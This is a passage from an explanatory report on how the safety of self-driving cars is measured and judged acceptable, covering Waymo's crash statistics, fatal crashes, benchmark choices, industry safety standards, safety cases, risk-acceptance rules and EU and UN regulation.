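*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made this problem widely known. Using the death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving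 before release.

Fleets are now much larger. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to the company's *From the road* (2026). At that rate, they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years. A company can collect this evidence only by exposing passengers and the rest of the public to the risk it is trying to measure.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a related lemma in their RSS paper. Suppose a flawed car has an accident with probability p on each drive, where p is below 0.1, and a tester observes 1/p drives. The chance of seeing no accident is

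(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

If the probability p of an accident on each drive is very small, a car has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1/p drives without one. A car that averages one accident in a million drives will therefore complete a million test drives without an accident more than a third of the time, so a test of that length cannot reliably distinguish it from a car that never has accidents. Tripling the number of drives cuts the chance of an accident-free test to about 5 per cent, in line with the rule of three.

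Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one accident per billion hours, which is far more driving than any fleet has recorded. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than 140 years at its 2026 pace.

### What happens when the software changes

These calculations assume that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing its software. Suppose a company releases a new version every six weeks and its fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Each version then covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit on that version's death rate of 12.5 per 100 million miles, about ten times the national average.

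A new version could also have a serious defect that doesn't show up in its record. A defect that killed one person every 50 million miles would be enough to push the death rate above the human average, but the version would still have a 62 per cent chance of completing its 24 million miles without a death.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a developer relying on statistics would have to collect the data again after every software change. That is too strict in practice, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged, and engineers can rerun old scenarios in simulation. But nobody can say exactly how much of the old evidence still applies, since a small change can have effects that the engineers didn't foresee.

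Less severe crashes are much more useful for checking updates because they are more common. At the rate Waymo reports, its cars would be in about 16 injury crashes in 24 million miles. A version that doubled the rate would be in about 32, so the company could detect the problem within weeks.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions in its published results. It points out that researchers also pool different manufacturers' products when they study features such as automatic emergency braking, and that most of its miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast. The pooled miles are reasonable evidence of whether the fleet has prevented injuries so far, but weaker evidence of how safe next month's software will be, or how safe the cars will be in a new climate. The cities in Waymo's results get almost no snow, but the company plans to open its service in Denver before the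 end of 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the vehicle. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
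|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo took the human figures from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly between neighbourhoods. Its benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

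The rates count each vehicle in a crash separately. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one vehicle involved in a crash per 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's involvement rate with human crashes per mile would therefore make the robotaxi look up to twice as dangerous as it is.

Waymo also had to account for differences in reporting. Under a standing order from NHTSA, companies have reported even trivial contacts. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers report far less, and NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, counting every 68 reported crashes as 100. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead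 of 82. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes for underreporting.

The estimated 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Based on the published percentages, Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected. By chance, that count could easily have been one or seven. If we treat the benchmark as exact, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. The figure for all injuries is much more precise because it is based on about 183 crashes, and its interval is about 79 to 85 per cent.

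These intervals account only for chance, not for a mistake in the benchmark or a missing case. For example, Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even if three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

### The crashes that remain

The reduction varies a great deal between types of crash. The table shows some of the crashes that caused any reported injury.

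| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Intersection crashes have almost disappeared, but front-to-rear crashes have fallen by only about half. They account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected sixth for human drivers.

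The main reason is that a car can avoid running into the vehicle ahead but has little control over the vehicle behind, as with the boxed-in car earlier. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, separated the two cases. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more, so the true difference could be zero.

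Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Only one case, the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and could plausibly bear some responsibility.

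That doesn't mean Waymo was blameless in the other crashes. In one rear-end crash, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In another, the Waymo started moving, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights for no stated reason. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo's own mistakes nearly always come from too much caution, such as stopping where it shouldn't or for too long.

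Blame for a sudden stop can be hard to settle even when the police reach a clear conclusion. In Denver on 27 August 2026, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped, empty Waymo. Both drivers complained that the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian waiting to cross. According to Westword, the police cited the rear driver for following too closely and said nothing indicated that the Waymo had caused the crash.

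Waymo's comparison also leaves out some crashes that its cars help cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

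The crash set off by braking for a plastic bag in the earlier example doesn't count in the comparison, because nobody touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes such cases because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nobody hit. That makes the comparison fair, but neither side measures how often drivers cause crashes that involve no contact with their own vehicles.

### The fatal crashes

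By 28 August 2026, Westword counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars. All three Waymos were empty, and none was considered at fault.

NBC Bay Area described a multi-car collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. A human driver had hit a Waymo from behind in standing traffic. Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 doesn't count as a driverless crash because Uber's test car had an operator behind the wheel.

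The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:30 am on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was signaling and slowing to turn right into a parking lot, and yielding to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. A motorcyclist hit the car's rear left corner and fell into the road. Less than a second later, another vehicle ran him over and drove off, according to the Waymo statement and local reporting relayed in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

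The third was in Dallas on the night of 7 August 2026. Police told FOX 4 (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*) that a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) adds details from Waymo and the police. The Waymo was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected the man 150 feet ahead and began to slow in case he entered its lane. The other vehicle, an SUV doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, threw him about 30 feet into the left rear of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph.

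In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, the police say the Waymo hit the man after he fell into its lane, while Waymo says he struck the side of its car. The police investigation was still open at the time. Alvarez reports that the police considered nobody at fault, although the SUV was speeding. That judgment doesn't settle whether the man would have lived if the SUV had kept to the speed limit.

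#### Involvement, fault and deaths

Waymo vehicles were involved in all three fatal crashes, but none counts as Waymo's fault. The freeway crash, which a Waymo helped to cause, killed nobody. A critic could accurately say that robotaxis have been in three fatal crashes, and a company could also accurately claim a perfect record on deaths if it counted only crashes that were its fault. Readers therefore need to know whether a count measures involvement or fault.

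Each count also needs a matching human figure. The national rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles counts deaths, not vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in the cities they studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two by the end of June, in San Francisco and Tempe. Drivers with the human rate would be in two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so luck remains a possible explanation for the lower count.

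Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish one. The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes doesn't show whether deaths have fallen as much, because that category combines serious injuries with deaths. In Waymo's human benchmark, serious crashes are roughly ten times as common as the fatal crashes in the IIHS data. If the category includes both of Waymo's fatal crashes, as its definition implies, then two of Waymo's only about three serious crashes were fatal. That high share may well be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95 per cent.

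#### Koopman's 20 years

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who also co-wrote the outside check of RSS, called Waymo's claim that it was already saving lives "hype". He calculated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. He assumed 50,000 rides a week, roughly Waymo's level in 2024, at 5 to 7 miles each. He also assumed that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three Waymo would need 300 million miles without a death.

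At 4 million miles a week, 300 million miles take about 75 weeks instead of 20 years, so distance is no longer the main obstacle. But Koopman's calculation required no fatal crashes, and there have been three. With three, the fleet would need about 775 million miles to show that it met his benchmark, but only about 350 million to show that it met the IIHS rate of 2.2. Both benchmarks are reasonable, and the difference between them is about two years of driving.

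Counting only crashes that were the car's fault would return Waymo's count of fatal crashes to zero, but the human rate would then also have to exclude crashes that were someone else's fault. If that halved the rate of 2.2, for example, Waymo would need to drive about 270 million miles without causing a fatal crash, which it has now done. Half is an assumption, because police records don't give a reliable figure. Koopman's objection also still applies. He called it wildly favourable to assume that software updates never add a defect.

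### Can outsiders trust the comparison?

Waymo designed the comparison, chose the benchmark and wrote the crash reports. In a January 2026 Bloomberg article, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper argued that nobody yet knew. A reply in The Argument, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, conceded that the analysis would be more credible if someone other than Waymo had done it, but pointed out that anyone could analyze the data.

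For the IIHS study, published in July, researchers read each company's reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Only 22 per cent of 736 incidents qualified, even counting the doubtful ones. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of qualifying crashes was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

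This is good evidence that the reduction isn't a product of Waymo's own method, but the evidence isn't fully independent because the mileage and crash descriptions still came from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that used a language model to classify federal crash reports, found that the companies' wording affects how readers assign roles. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the company's description in only seven. People reading the same descriptions may make similar mistakes, so the IIHS figure of five crashes with a Waymo as the main contributor could be too low.

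The IIHS study also covered too few miles to reveal anything about deaths. It found no fatal crashes involving Waymos, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.1 over the same distance, and would have had none about a third of the time.

#### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, is much higher than the 1.49 from IIHS. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas IIHS uses reported crashes from the whole urban area. The years and cities also differ.

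Both choices are defensible, but they affect the result. Comparing Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 with the lower IIHS benchmark shrinks the reduction from 82 to 55 per cent. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries that people often wouldn't report. Waymo's rate is still well below the benchmark, so the conclusion that its cars are in fewer injury crashes is much better supported than the exact percentage.

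By contrast, Impact NYC claims in a report quoted by Miller (2026) that Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death is significantly higher than that of New York's for-hire cars. Miller rejects this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures, which amount to about one such crash per 90 million miles. To beat that rate, professional drivers in a dense city would have to be roughly 20 times as safe as the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, unless the report defined serious crashes differently for the two groups.

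#### Roads, drivers and empty seats

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and no benchmark can fully correct for that. In the IIHS data, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads tend to cause fewer injuries. Other differences may bias the comparison against Waymo. Crashes are more common late at night, and neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day, so a robotaxi fleet that does much of its driving at night would look less safe than it is.

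The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, used a harder benchmark, comparing Waymo's record over 25 million miles with that of human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries. This benchmark excludes older cars but still includes drunk drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

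Robotaxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. About half the Waymos in the crashes IIHS studied had no passengers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference between self-driving and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes, empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

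### Other companies' records

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies don't publish enough to calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and no national rule requires them to. Tesla also redacts most of the important information in its crash reports, as Understanding AI notes. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August until the review in spring 2026. Without mileage figures, the lack of reported injury crashes could reflect either safe driving or very little driving.

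Some comparisons don't need mileage. Jang compared how often driverless cars from all companies hit the vehicle ahead in severe rear-end crashes with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. For every 100 crashes in which a self-driving car was hit from behind, there were about 12 in which one hit the vehicle ahead, with an interval of 5 to 23. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, but the interval ran from 0 to 45 because the other companies had so few crashes.

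The method assumes that being hit from behind depends only on how much a car drives. If self-driving cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. The ratio also can't show how often any company's cars crash. IIHS counted ten crashes involving Zoox, another robotaxi developer, that were probably or possibly serious enough to report to the police, none of them in driverless operation. Ten crashes would be more than twice the human rate if the cars had driven a million miles, but a quarter of it if they had driven ten million.

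## How is the remaining risk judged acceptable before release?

A company can't show before releasing its driverless cars that they will never cause an accident, and any crash record it has comes from older software. Somebody still has to judge that the remaining risk is low enough and defend that judgement to the people who will bear the risk.

The car industry's main safety standards require engineers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than guarantee that no accident will happen. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's valid moral standards. No car could meet a standard that required the absence of all risk, because any brake can fail. Such a standard would also give engineers no way to tell a good brake from a bad one, which they can do by asking whether a failure is rare enough,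 given the harm it would do. However, engineers can't measure society's moral standards by testing a car, so they need another way to set the limit on acceptable risk.

### Four standards

Four documents each cover a different kind of problem. The last column shows how each problem might harm a pedestrian behind a parked van.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A brake valve sticks |
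| ISO 21448 | Equipment that works but isn't good enough, and gaps in the specification | Nobody specified that the car should slow where its view is blocked |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning | The training images show few children, so the network detects them late |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole system | The developer's argument leaves out hidden pedestrians |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and how easily somebody could prevent the harm. The last rating, controllability, normally depends on a driver who can brake or steer. Koopman and Widen call this rating potentially problematic for a car with nobody in it.

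They also say that engineers tend to apply the standard by reducing each hazard until none poses an unreasonable risk by itself, then treating the car as safe. The total risk can still be unreasonable if there are enough hazards. If a car had 1,000 hazards that each killed one person per 10 billion miles, each would look negligible, but together they would kill one person every 10 million miles, about eight times the US average. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding the risks up. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the official guidance on the European rules, warn that simple addition can lead to wrong conclusions, because the remaining hazards mostly arise in rare conditions. The public bears the total risk, so a developer needs to estimate it, but the estimate's accuracy is limited by the guesses about the rarest hazards.

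ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on processes for machine learning, including monitoring after release. Nolte and colleagues point out that it starts from requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole car, and doesn't explain how to connect those requirements to a network's performance. Suppose a network detects 99.5 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of test images. The pedestrians it misses may be distant figures that the car will detect a moment later, or children at bumper height. An engineer can't tell from the percentage alone how much danger somebody behind a van is in.

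UL 4600 has the widest scope. It counts injuries to people and animals as losses, and also damage to property and the environment. It recognises that a developer may still be quite uncertain about the risk at release, and requires the developer to keep measuring safety indicators on the road. But the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means in it, which gives them a lot of freedom.

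### A safety case for a hidden pedestrian

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A full safety case for a self-driving car covers thousands of hazards, but the example below covers only one and uses invented figures.

The developer begins with a claim specific enough to test. For example, the claim might be that, within its ODD, the car will seriously injure a hidden pedestrian no more than twice in 100 million passes of a parked van. "The car is safe near parked vans" would be too vague. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls such a limit a scenario-based criterion and distinguishes it from a global criterion, which covers all of the car's driving.

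Next comes the argument. The car slows to 12 mph wherever a van blocks its view, so it avoids most people who step out and hits the others gently. Suppose that at 30 mph it would hit 20 people per million passes and seriously injure a quarter of them. At 12 mph it would hit five and seriously injure one in 1,000 of those. If the car fails to slow on one pass in 1,000, the number of serious injuries per million passes is

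(1/1,000 × 20 × 1/4) + (999/1,000 × 5 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.01.

The risk is one per 100 million passes, half the limit. About half of it comes from the rare passes where the car doesn't slow, and the rest from ordinary passes where it does.

The developer now needs evidence for each figure, and each piece of evidence depends on an assumption.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
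| The car slows on at least 999 passes in 1,000 | 3,000 test passes with no failure, which is enough by the rule of three | The test streets resemble the rest of the ODD |
| People step out as often as the calculation supposes | Months of recordings from the same streets | People behave the same way near a driverless car |
| The car detects them and brakes in time | Track tests with dummies, then simulated variations | The simulator reproduces late detections, and the road isn't icy |
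| Collisions at low speed rarely cause serious injury | Records of past collisions | The people in those records were as fragile as the people on these streets |

Even if every figure is right, the calculation may understate the risk, because it assumes that the car is no more likely to miss a dangerous van than a harmless one. Suppose the car fails to slow only beside ice-cream vans with an open hatch, and people step out from behind these ten times as often as from behind other vans. The risk from those failures then rises from 0.5 to 5 serious injuries per 100 million passes, which is above the limit. The 3,000 test passes wouldn't reveal this if none of them involved an ice-cream van.

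The developer could test ice-cream vans separately, or make the car slow for every stationary vehicle whatever its type. Either would resolve this doubt, but only because somebody has thought of ice-cream vans. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* also calls for sufficient confidence that the risk in unknown scenarios won't exceed any of the limits. The developer can't fill in a row of the table for unknown scenarios, but it can describe how widely its engineers searched and how quickly they would notice a new problem on the road.

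*Risk Management Core* (2023) therefore splits a safety case into two parts. The primary argument connects the evidence to the claim, as above, and a separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence. Here, the developer might show that engineers who hadn't worked on the software chose the test streets, and that simulated stopping distances matched those on the track.

Some requirements are too general to check with a single test. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* gives the example of a rule that an ADS must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This is close to a promise never to cause an accident, but the developer has to argue which collisions count as foreseeable and preventable. Statistics on how often a scenario occurs in the ODD can help to show whether it is foreseeable, and a comparison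 with a human driver can help to show whether a collision was preventable. For example, a child running out from behind an ice-cream van is plainly foreseeable, but whether the collision is preventable depends on how slowly a careful driver would have passed.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) outlines how the company reviews readiness before a deployment, then monitors whether the cars meet the measures used to approve it.

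Waymo later described a "safety determination lifecycle", which *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises as layered, credible and dynamic. Engineers sort hazards into layers and match each hazard to an explicit criterion the release must meet. One published example of such a criterion is the comparison with NIEON, the attentive reference driver described earlier. To make the process credible, the company assesses whether its arguments are reasonable and its set of criteria is complete.

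The dynamic part is the most useful for judging the remaining risk. Waymo treats its figures for the criteria as predictions until the cars are on the road. Suppose it predicts 16 injury crashes over a new version's first 24 million miles and the cars have 30. If the prediction were right, the chance of 30 or more would be about one in 1,000, so the company would have good reason to reopen the approval.

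This process is much better than waiting for the test cars to seem good enough, but the company that profits from a release still helps choose the criteria and then decides whether it has met them. Koopman and Widen warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret a standard in whatever way costs them least. Their warning isn't about Waymo in particular, but it is a good reason to have outsiders check the safety case.

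### Three rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable

The limit of two serious injuries per 100 million passes in the example was an assumption. Engineers have several rules for choosing a limit, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists the ones they have applied to self-driving cars or could borrow from other industries.

British industry often uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A developer must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. This resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence but favours safety more, because a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves is still required.

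A second rule, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, is that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. This rule doesn't require putting a price on a human life, but someone has to choose which existing system to compare against.

The third is the positive risk balance described earlier. It comes from a 2017 report by an ethics commission that the German transport ministry appointed. The commission wrote that authorities could not justify licensing automated systems unless these promised to reduce harm compared with human driving. This makes a positive balance a minimum requirement, and the commission set other conditions too. Koopman and Widen note that industry discussions usually mention only the risk balance and omit the other conditions, such as the ban on a car using personal characteristics to choose a victim when a crash is unavoidable.

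The same car can pass one of these rules and fail another. Suppose a company's current robotaxi has two sensors on its front corners, which detect people behind parked vans sooner than its roof sensors do. The company plans a cheaper model without the corner sensors. Suppose also that human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the current robotaxi 0.4 and the cheaper model 0.5.

| Rule | May the company drop the sensors? | Reason |
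|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes | 0.5 is well below the human figure of 1.2 |
| At least as good as the existing system | No, if the existing system is the present robotaxi | 0.5 is above 0.4 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | It depends on what the sensors cost | They prevent 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles |

If each car drives 250,000 miles in its lifetime, 400 cars will cover 100 million miles. At £300 a car, the sensors would cost £120,000 and prevent 0.1 deaths, which is £1.2 million for each death prevented. Under ALARP, the company would almost certainly have to fit them. At £30,000 a car, they would cost £120 million for each death prevented, and the company could probably leave them out.

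Each rule has a drawback. A positive risk balance puts no pressure on a company to improve once its cars are safer than human drivers. Under GAMAB, comparing the cheaper model with the present robotaxi penalises the company for having built a very safe car, while a rival that never fitted the sensors could sell the same design. Comparing it with human-driven taxis instead gives the same answer as a positive risk balance. ALARP maintains the pressure to improve, but the company usually knows the costs better than anyone else and can exaggerate them.

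ALARP works well with a positive risk balance. A company could treat a positive balance as the minimum for release and then add every reasonably practicable precaution. Neither rule limits the risk to any one person, but a railway rule called minimum endogenous mortality caps the extra risk of death that a technology may impose on an individual, usually at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

### An accepted rate is an expected number of crashes

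A company should expect a number of crashes equal to the crash rate it accepts multiplied by the distance it drives, whatever rule it uses. Waymo's cars have had about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, they cover about 208 million miles a year. If the rate stays the same, Waymo can expect about 2.3 such crashes a year, and the chance of a year with none is e^(−2.3), or about 10 per cent.

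By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would be in about 44 such crashes over the same distance. Approving the fleet therefore means accepting that it will probably be in a serious crash within the year, though probably in far fewer than human drivers would be. If the fleet drove ten times as far at the same crash rate, it would be in about 23 serious crashes a year, and the chance of a year with none would be around one in 10 billion. These figures include crashes that other people cause.

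The European Commission gives an indicative limit for new self-driving vehicles of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. At that rate, 1,500 vehicles each running ten hours a day would be involved in about one death every two years, and 100,000 vehicles would be involved in about 36 deaths a year.

The Commission's limit is hourly, so the number of deaths it permits per mile depends on average speed. At 30 mph it permits one death per 300 million miles, but at 15 mph it permits one per 150 million. A slow city fleet could therefore have twice as many deaths per mile as a faster one and still meet the limit. Ciuffo and colleagues say that manufacturers may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip. They also note that the indicative limit comes from overall accident data, so it doesn't reflect how well competent and careful people drive.

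Under ALARP, a company has to keep reducing risk where it reasonably can, even when it is within a limit of this kind. Suppose it expects three serious crashes in a year and has only two, but one of them resulted from a fault that it could fix cheaply. It would still have to fix that fault.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen object to judging a car by its net risk alone. In one of their hypothetical cases, self-driving cars halve the total number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If 1,000 people died in a year before, 200 of them pedestrians, 500 would die now, 400 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 800 to 100. The cars would easily achieve a positive risk balance, but they would shift risk from people in vehicles to pedestrians.

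A system can also drive negligently despite a good average safety record. US regulators recalled a driving automation system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that this behavior prevents rear-end collisions and saves lives overall. Even then, the maker would be deliberately breaking the law, and could face a negligence claim if the car hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected.

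Recurrent defects are the third problem. A fleet that prevented 40 serious crashes a year could hit two fire engines a year because of the same software fault and still have an excellent record. The people in those fire engines would reasonably expect the company to fix the fault. Koopman and Widen report that NHTSA looks for such patterns and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall benefit. For example, NHTSA investigated one driver-assistance system over at least 14 crashes involving emergency vehicles that injured 15 people and killed one.

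They therefore propose to redefine "acceptable" as meeting every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case. A positive risk balance can be one constraint. Others might limit the risk that a particular group faces, require obedience to traffic law or forbid a pattern of similar crashes. They also widen the definition of a loss to include harm to the public without a collision, such as when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and count losses regardless of who is to blame.

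The usual reply is that delaying release also causes deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled. Waymo's figures show how much harm delay could do. If human drivers covered its 208 million miles a year instead, there would be about 41 more serious crashes a year, assuming they crashed at the rate in Waymo's benchmark.

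This is a serious argument, and Koopman and Widen themselves accept that some constraints might reduce a system's net benefits, possibly including its net safety. But the argument works best for a fleet that already has a long record. Before release, nobody knows whether the cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers or 10 per cent more dangerous. The argument also assumes that each robotaxi trip replaces a trip by a human driver. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may draw passengers away from public transport, which is far safer than driving, in which case more robotaxi trips could mean more deaths.

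Meeting a constraint also needn't delay a whole fleet. A company whose cars handle fire engines badly could keep the cars away from emergency scenes and operate them elsewhere while it fixes the software. A conflict arises only when the fix would take a long time and the company can't avoid the dangerous situation in the meantime. The company then has to justify the extra risk to the people who bear it, and the number of lives saved elsewhere is only part of that justification.

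### What regulators require

#### The European Union

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of self-driving vehicle before it goes on sale. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and supplies a documented safety argument. The authority checks the argument, audits the company's safety management and runs tests. Approval means that the authority judges the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

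The EU's rules allow for some collisions with hidden pedestrians. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact.

Taken literally, the second requirement measures how much the car slows before a collision, not how badly it hurts anyone. A car that slows from 50 km/h to 30 km/h before hitting a child passes. By Waymo's account, its car in Santa Monica slowed from 17 mph to just under 6 mph, a reduction of about 18 km/h, so it might have failed even though the impact was much gentler. The manufacturer also has to show that the overall risk is reasonable, which partly makes up for this. But *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* finds it unclear how anyone could use the EU's definition of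 safety to address concerns beyond net accident statistics, such as those raised by Koopman and Widen.

The EU also limits how many people bear the risk at first. Under its small-series scheme, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift this cap, first for cars that park themselves.

#### The United Nations

The UN rules approved in June 2026 exist in two versions because two international agreements cover vehicle standards. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, under which the US, Canada and China voted, does not provide for this mutual recognition.

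The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the United Nations' July notice, it will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. A successful objection seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and approved the rules unanimously. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate in June, when it said the rules should take effect in about a month.

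Both versions require a safety case. The other main duties in the 1998 version, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), are a safety management system, validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitoring after release. According to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that version contains no single performance number and takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. Countries could therefore accept different levels of risk under the same text.

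#### Britain and the United States

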